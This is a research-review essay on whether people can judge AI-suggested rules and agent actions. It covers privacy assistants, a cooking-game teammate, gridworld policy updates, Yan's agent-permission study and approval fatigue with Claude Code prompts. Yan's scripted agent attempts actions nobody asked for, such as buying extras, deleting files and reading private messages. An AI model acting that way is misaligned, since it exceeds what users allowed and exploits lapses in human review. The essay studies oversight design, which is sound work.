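If an app detects that Eric has become less willing to be visible at weekends, it can suggest a rule, but the suggestion helps him only if he can tell whether the rule is right. The 2008 simulation couldn't test whether users can judge a suggested rule, because its simulated users accepted every change the program ranked first. Experiments with real people can test this, although most cover only one part of the approval loop.

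### Recommended settings that people kept

*Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) describes a field study of a "personalised privacy assistant", an Android app that recommends which permissions to give other apps. The 72 participants used their own phones. 49 had the assistant and 23 did not, according to *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), a Carnegie Mellon news article. The assistant asked a few questions about the apps on the person's phone, matched the answers to one of a small number of privacy profiles, and recommended settings the person could accept or reject. Both groups then received daily "nudges", messages about what their apps had been doing, such as sharing their location several times.

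People adopted 78.7% of the recommendations and later changed 5.1% of the settings they had adopted.

The rejections suggest that people weren't simply accepting everything. The low rate of later changes is harder to interpret, because people may keep a setting that suits them or one they have forgotten. The nudges make forgetting a less likely explanation, since they prompted participants to review and change other settings. But an earlier draft of *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) describes nudges that each covered one kind of permission and named only a few apps, so someone could easily finish the study without being reminded of a particular setting.

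According to the draft, the profiles came from the settings of 84 people, collected after a week of nudges. The researchers grouped these settings by kind of app, permission and the purpose of the request. All 84 people had "rooted" phones, which owners modify to gain full control of the system. Seventy-eight were men and the median age was 23, so the profiles might suit other users less well.

The study suggests that people will use a veto over learned settings and mostly stand by their choices. It doesn't show that the veto made the settings better, because no group had an assistant that applied the same recommendations without asking. The assistant also made its recommendations at the start, so the study tested whether people would adopt a learned profile, not how they would respond to a series of changes over months.

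### Editing a teammate's policy between games

People can also change a policy themselves. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) had 50 people play a cooking game with an AI teammate. The two players scored points by delivering soups. Each person played four games in each of two kitchens. In the first kitchen, a barrier separated the players, so they had to pass ingredients to each other. In the second, they could work separately, but soups that mixed onions and tomatoes earned more and were easier to make together.

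The researchers randomly assigned ten people to each of five conditions:

| Teammate's policy | Could the player read it? | What happened between games |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Yes | The player edited the tree |
| Decision tree | Yes | The program retrained the tree on the player's recent games |
| Decision tree | Yes | The player looked at the tree, which stayed the same |
| Decision tree | No | Nothing |
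| Neural network | No | Nothing |

In the second kitchen, people who could edit the tree scored higher than people in any of the other three tree conditions. People who could only look at the tree did no better than those who played with the same tree without seeing it. In the first kitchen, editing gave no significant advantage.

The neural network beat every version of the tree in the first kitchen. In the second, it beat all but the one players could edit, where the difference was not significant. But the network was a stronger player to begin with. In simulated games before the study, it averaged 295 points in the second kitchen, compared with 171 for the tree. Comparing the network with the editable tree therefore mixes the effects of readability and initial skill.

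The retrained tree is the closest comparison with training on feedback. After each game, the program updated a model of how the person played and trained the teammate for five minutes to work with that model, keeping the old tree if the new one was worse. The player could read the resulting tree but couldn't refuse it. Editing led to higher scores, but the editors had unlimited time, and five minutes isn't much for this kind of training. The program also had to infer what the player wanted from how they played, whereas an editor could put it directly into the tree.

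The editors received no suggestions, so the experiment tested manual editing rather than approval of suggested changes. Each condition also had different participants. No experiment covered here had the same users both review suggested changes and use a model trained once on their feedback, which would be the most direct test of the two approaches.

Editing by hand suited some people much better than others. Participants who were familiar with decision trees improved more from game to game in the second kitchen. Usability scores for the editing screen averaged 58, but some people gave it more than 75 and others less than 35. The trees were small, with two or three leaves at the start and a limit of 16. A program that proposed edits might help people who can judge a change but can't construct one. There was room to improve, since two simple hand-written programs scored 408 by cooperating in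 the second kitchen, and no group came near that.

### Telling whether an update helped

The experiment in *Assessing Policy Updates* comes closer to the approval step, because participants accepted or rejected updates that a program had chosen. The 280 participants guided an agent around a grid. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each step. The researchers told everyone these rules and could therefore calculate which of two policies was better by the standard participants were using.

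In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent, corrected any moves they disagreed with, and received an update. The program chose the update from a small bank of policies that the researchers had trained in advance, picking a nearby one that agreed with as many of the corrections as possible.

One group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. They differed in which board they watched:

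- the board on which they had just corrected the agent;
- a board chosen at random;
- the board on which the two policies' scores differed most.

In the group with automatic updates, the new policy had a better average score across 18 test boards 65% of the time. In the remaining cases, people's feedback made the agent worse or didn't improve it.

When an update didn't help, people who watched the board they had corrected picked the right policy only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who watched the board with the biggest difference were right 72.7% of the time. If 35 out of 100 updates are unhelpful, the first group would accept about 20 of them and the second about ten.

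The familiar board misled people because the program had chosen the update to fit their corrections on that board. Such an update is likely to look good there even if it causes trouble elsewhere. An approval screen that only replays Eric's complaint about Bob has the same fault. It shows Eric that Bob can now get through, as intended, but not who else can.

The experiment also tested the effect of approval directly. All participants corrected the agent for five rounds, and the same method turned their corrections into updates. Agents whose updates took effect automatically scored 8.11 on average. When participants decided whether to accept each update after watching the most revealing board, the average was 9.77. It was 9.02 when they watched a random board instead, so the benefit of approval depends partly on what people see before they decide.

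This study differs considerably from Eric's app. The researchers knew the exact value of every outcome, so an automatic test could have rejected the bad updates without asking anyone. The program also used those values to find the most revealing board. An app has no measure of how much Eric minds each disclosure, so it needs his approval, but it also can't calculate which example would be most informative to him. Participants also judged the agent's behavior without being able to read its policy.

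### Approving each action or writing rules first

Yan's experiment tested whether people protect themselves better by deciding each action as it comes up or by setting standing rules. Yan analysed data from 113 participants in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day, as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans.

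The day's tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. In the other seven, the agent overreached by trying to call the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages, and announce the trip in a public post.

One group allowed or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight and referring ten to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

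| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules led to fewer prompts but weaker protection. After adjusting for differences between the actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan estimates that people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), or allowed about 1.4 more overreach actions per person. The gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions stayed high in all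 three groups.

Participants put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore personally approved about 90% of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

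The approval rates in the table aren't fully comparable, because anyone who chose "never" saw no prompts for that category, and the people who did see prompts may already have been more permissive. This can't explain the whole gap, because a gap remains when all overreach actions are counted, whether or not they led to a prompt. Under standing rules, 60.4% of these actions went ahead, compared with 40.3% when people had to approve each action.

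People with rules approved overreach more often than people who approved every action or people with automated review. Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many prompts, doesn't explain this well either, because people with rules had far fewer prompts than the first group and about as many as the second. The mix of prompts doesn't seem to matter much. Overreach made up about 39% of prompts for people who approved everything, 52% for people with rules and 70% for people with automated review, but the approval rates don't follow that order. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check, but this is a guess because Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons.

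Users may have welcomed some of the overreach. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, including all 31 people whose rules caused the agent to ask first. Excluding that call, the approval rates fall to 32% for people asked to approve every action, 40% with automated review and 61% with standing rules, so the call doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible. Before the task, participants answered two example questions in each category. Someone might let the agent pay a small necessary fee but never let it buy an optional extra, so neither "allow" nor "never" would suit both. A person's two answers differed in 66 cases, and 53 of those led to an "ask" rule. But people also hesitated when their answers agreed. Of the 22 cases where they had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, only 11 led to the corresponding rule.

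People missed their clearest chance to block overreach in the private information category. Both actions there were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any required action. Only ten of the 35 people chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance which actions would come up, and a ban might have seemed too strict. Across all categories, "ask" rules prompted people 56 times about a kind of overreach they had earlier said the agent should never commit, and they approved it 24 times.

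Automated review had a similar weakness. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, who approved almost half of them. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions, including the ride to the airport.

People with rules finished only 13 seconds sooner on average than people who approved every action, a difference that could be due to chance. They spent about half a minute writing the four rules. On later days the rules would already exist, so the saving might rise to about 45 seconds a day if people kept answering at the same speed.

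Yan's results need replication. Yan is the study's only author, and the scripted day involved no real money or accounts. Yan first assigned people to conditions at random, then recruited 19 more for the standing-rules group alone, bringing it to 35. Among the 94 people from the randomised phase, the gap between standing rules and approving every action was slightly larger than in the full sample, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of those 94 people had written rules. The three designs also differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the result.

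More importantly for the approval loop, participants wrote their rules from scratch, for four broad categories, before the agent had done anything, and nobody offered them narrower rules based on their own decisions. A suggestion such as "Never read private messages? You have refused this twice" would give people more information than a blank form, and might persuade more of them to commit to a rule. Yan's experiment doesn't test such suggestions, but it does show that people who can write standing rules won't necessarily use them to settle anything.

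### What happens after hundreds of prompts

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, and programmers who use coding agents may see far more. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people clicking "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve.

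A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97 out of 100 commands are fine, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. How people handle the other three is a better measure of their care.

The blog Hyrax describes an Anthropic test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier caught 937 (89%). People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

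The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands caught fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main cause of the misses, because people missed about five dangerous commands out of six even early in a session. They may not have recognised the danger, or they may already have been in the habit of approving. Sending fewer prompts would help a tired reviewer, but someone who doesn't understand a command needs a better description of what it will do.

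Anthropic published its figures to support a change that lets its agent work longer without interruption, so it has a commercial interest in showing that manual review works badly. A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. The result also depends on what counts as dangerous. In the Conleash test, which counted crossings of a user's permission boundary, automatic mode missed nearly all of them.

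People seem to review larger proposals more critically. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its prompts, and infers that they read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. They may instead reject more plans because a plan gives them more to disagree with, and because they sometimes want a different plan even when the first is reasonable. Either way, people do use their veto when they are shown a whole proposal.

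A suggested rule is more like a plan than a permission prompt, because it arrives less often and affects many later actions. That gives some reason to hope that people will read it, but it also makes a careless click more harmful. If Eric wrongly accepts a rule that allows every email to Dana, the agent can keep sending them until he notices, rather than sending just the one email he would have approved at a prompt.

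### Feeling in control, understanding the policy and getting the right result

In Yan's experiment, people with standing rules let through one and a half times as many overreach actions as people who approved every action. Yet when participants rated their experience afterwards, they reported high control in all three designs, and the ratings for standing rules didn't differ reliably from those for the other two. This was also true of how well they had understood what each decision allowed, how hard the process had been, how unsure they had felt about their choices, and whether they would use the interface for a real assistant.

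Satisfaction was an equally poor guide in *Assessing Policy Updates*. On a seven-point scale, people who watched the board they had corrected rated the demonstrations 4.98, and people who watched the most revealing board rated them 4.90, not a significant difference. The first group also agreed more strongly that the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. The demonstrations did show them the change on that board, but they accepted more than half of the unhelpful updates.

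In the cooking game, by contrast, Paleja and colleagues found that participants generally gave better ratings to teammates that performed better. In the second kitchen, people who edited the tree found the teamwork more fluent than did people who played with the hidden tree or the retrained one. The difference is probably because players learned their score for every game. Someone whose phone shares too much, or whose agent reads too many messages, may never see anything go wrong.

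Spice reports that people who had the privacy assistant felt more comfortable with their settings than people who didn't. Comfort is valuable in itself, but it doesn't show that the settings do what people want, because a person can also be comfortable with a setting she has stopped thinking about.

A person can understand a policy without being able to improve it, like the players who could only look at the tree. A person can also understand every word of a rule without foreseeing what it will do. Yan's participants had read that "ask" meant the agent would pause for their decision, but they probably didn't foresee how often they would then say yes.

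A study of an approval loop should therefore separately measure people's sense of control, their understanding of the policy, and the policy's accuracy. Researchers can ask people how much control they feel they have. To test understanding, they can describe a new request and have people predict what the policy will do with it. To measure accuracy, they can compare the policy's decisions with what people say they want on a random sample of requests, including ones people never complained about. Eric might do well on the first two measures and badly on the third. He could feel in charge and correctly predict that his co-workers can see him until six, without knowing that they look him up on Friday evenings.

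One result in *Assessing Policy Updates* suggests that a good display can help people's confidence in an agent better match its performance. At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a cash bonus. Among those who had watched the most revealing boards, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who chose to play themselves. The other groups showed no such difference.

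### Designs that keep review careful

The simplest improvement is to choose better examples for the approval screen. *Assessing Policy Updates* suggests combining a familiar case, to show that the update dealt with the person's feedback, with one where the old and new policies differ most. An app can't calculate which case Eric would mind most, but it can pick out any requests the change would newly allow from people he has refused before, such as Steve.

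Yan proposes that permission screens also preview some typical actions that would trigger a prompt under "ask" and estimate how often this would happen. A user who learns that "ask before spending money" means six prompts a day might set a spending limit instead. Yan also suggests allowing one-time exceptions, so that people can choose "never" without worrying about the rare case when they would say yes.

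For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. This is reasonable for moving an advertisement to the trash, but not for reviewing suggested rules. If a rule took effect because Eric hadn't answered in ten seconds, he would lose the protection that the approval step was supposed to give him.

Reminders give people a second chance to catch a mistake. In an earlier phone study by Sadeh's group, 23 participants could change their permissions whenever they liked for a week, then received daily nudges. According to Campus Technology's *People are Shocked — Shocked! — When They Learn Just How Much Mobile Data* (2015), during the nudge phase they reviewed their permissions 69 times, withdrew 122 permissions from 47 apps and granted six. Evidently, they disliked many settings that they hadn't found by themselves, even with the controls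 available. Sadeh cautioned that neither nudges nor permission controls are a complete solution, because the number of settings can overwhelm people.

The content of a reminder matters too. Liu and colleagues report in their draft that, when they collected data for their profiles, people followed up on 23.9% of nudges that mentioned targeted advertising and 17.8% of the others. An approval loop could send similar messages about rules the person has accepted: "Since you extended this rule in March, co-workers have seen your location 14 times after five o'clock." This gives Eric information that didn't exist when he clicked "accept". But people acted on even the more successful nudges less than a quarter of the time, so nudges can't replace a careful first review.

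Showing people the reason for a request can make them more selective, but it can also make them more willing to agree. In the same data, participants denied 13.5% of permissions when the screen showed a purpose and 20.0% when it didn't. They distinguished between purposes, denying 25% of permissions for targeted advertising and 12.7% of those an app needed for its own functions. The lower denial rate when a purpose was shown doesn't prove that reasons make people more willing to agree, because the researchers could show purposes for only some apps, and those apps may have been more acceptable anyway. Designers should still test whether an explanation helps people reject bad suggestions, not just whether it raises the acceptance rate.

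A system can also save people's attention for the decisions that need it. The Personalized Privacy Assistant Project, the research programme behind the phone study, aims to build assistants that configure many settings semi-automatically, ask users to confirm uncertain ones, and occasionally prompt them to reconsider. This would greatly reduce the number of questions, but users would never be asked about wrong predictions made with high confidence if the system checked only uncertain ones, so it also needs some random checks.

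None of these measures shows whether a particular reviewer is still paying attention. The program could test this by occasionally suggesting a rule that the reviewer should reject, such as one that would let in someone she has refused several times. Accepting the rule would have no effect, and the program would then tell her that it was a test. Anthropic's test used dangerous commands to measure reviewers in much the same way. A company might reasonably do this with its firewall administrator if she had agreed to it. In a personal app, the tests could be annoying, and users who had fallen for one might start to distrust the real suggestions.
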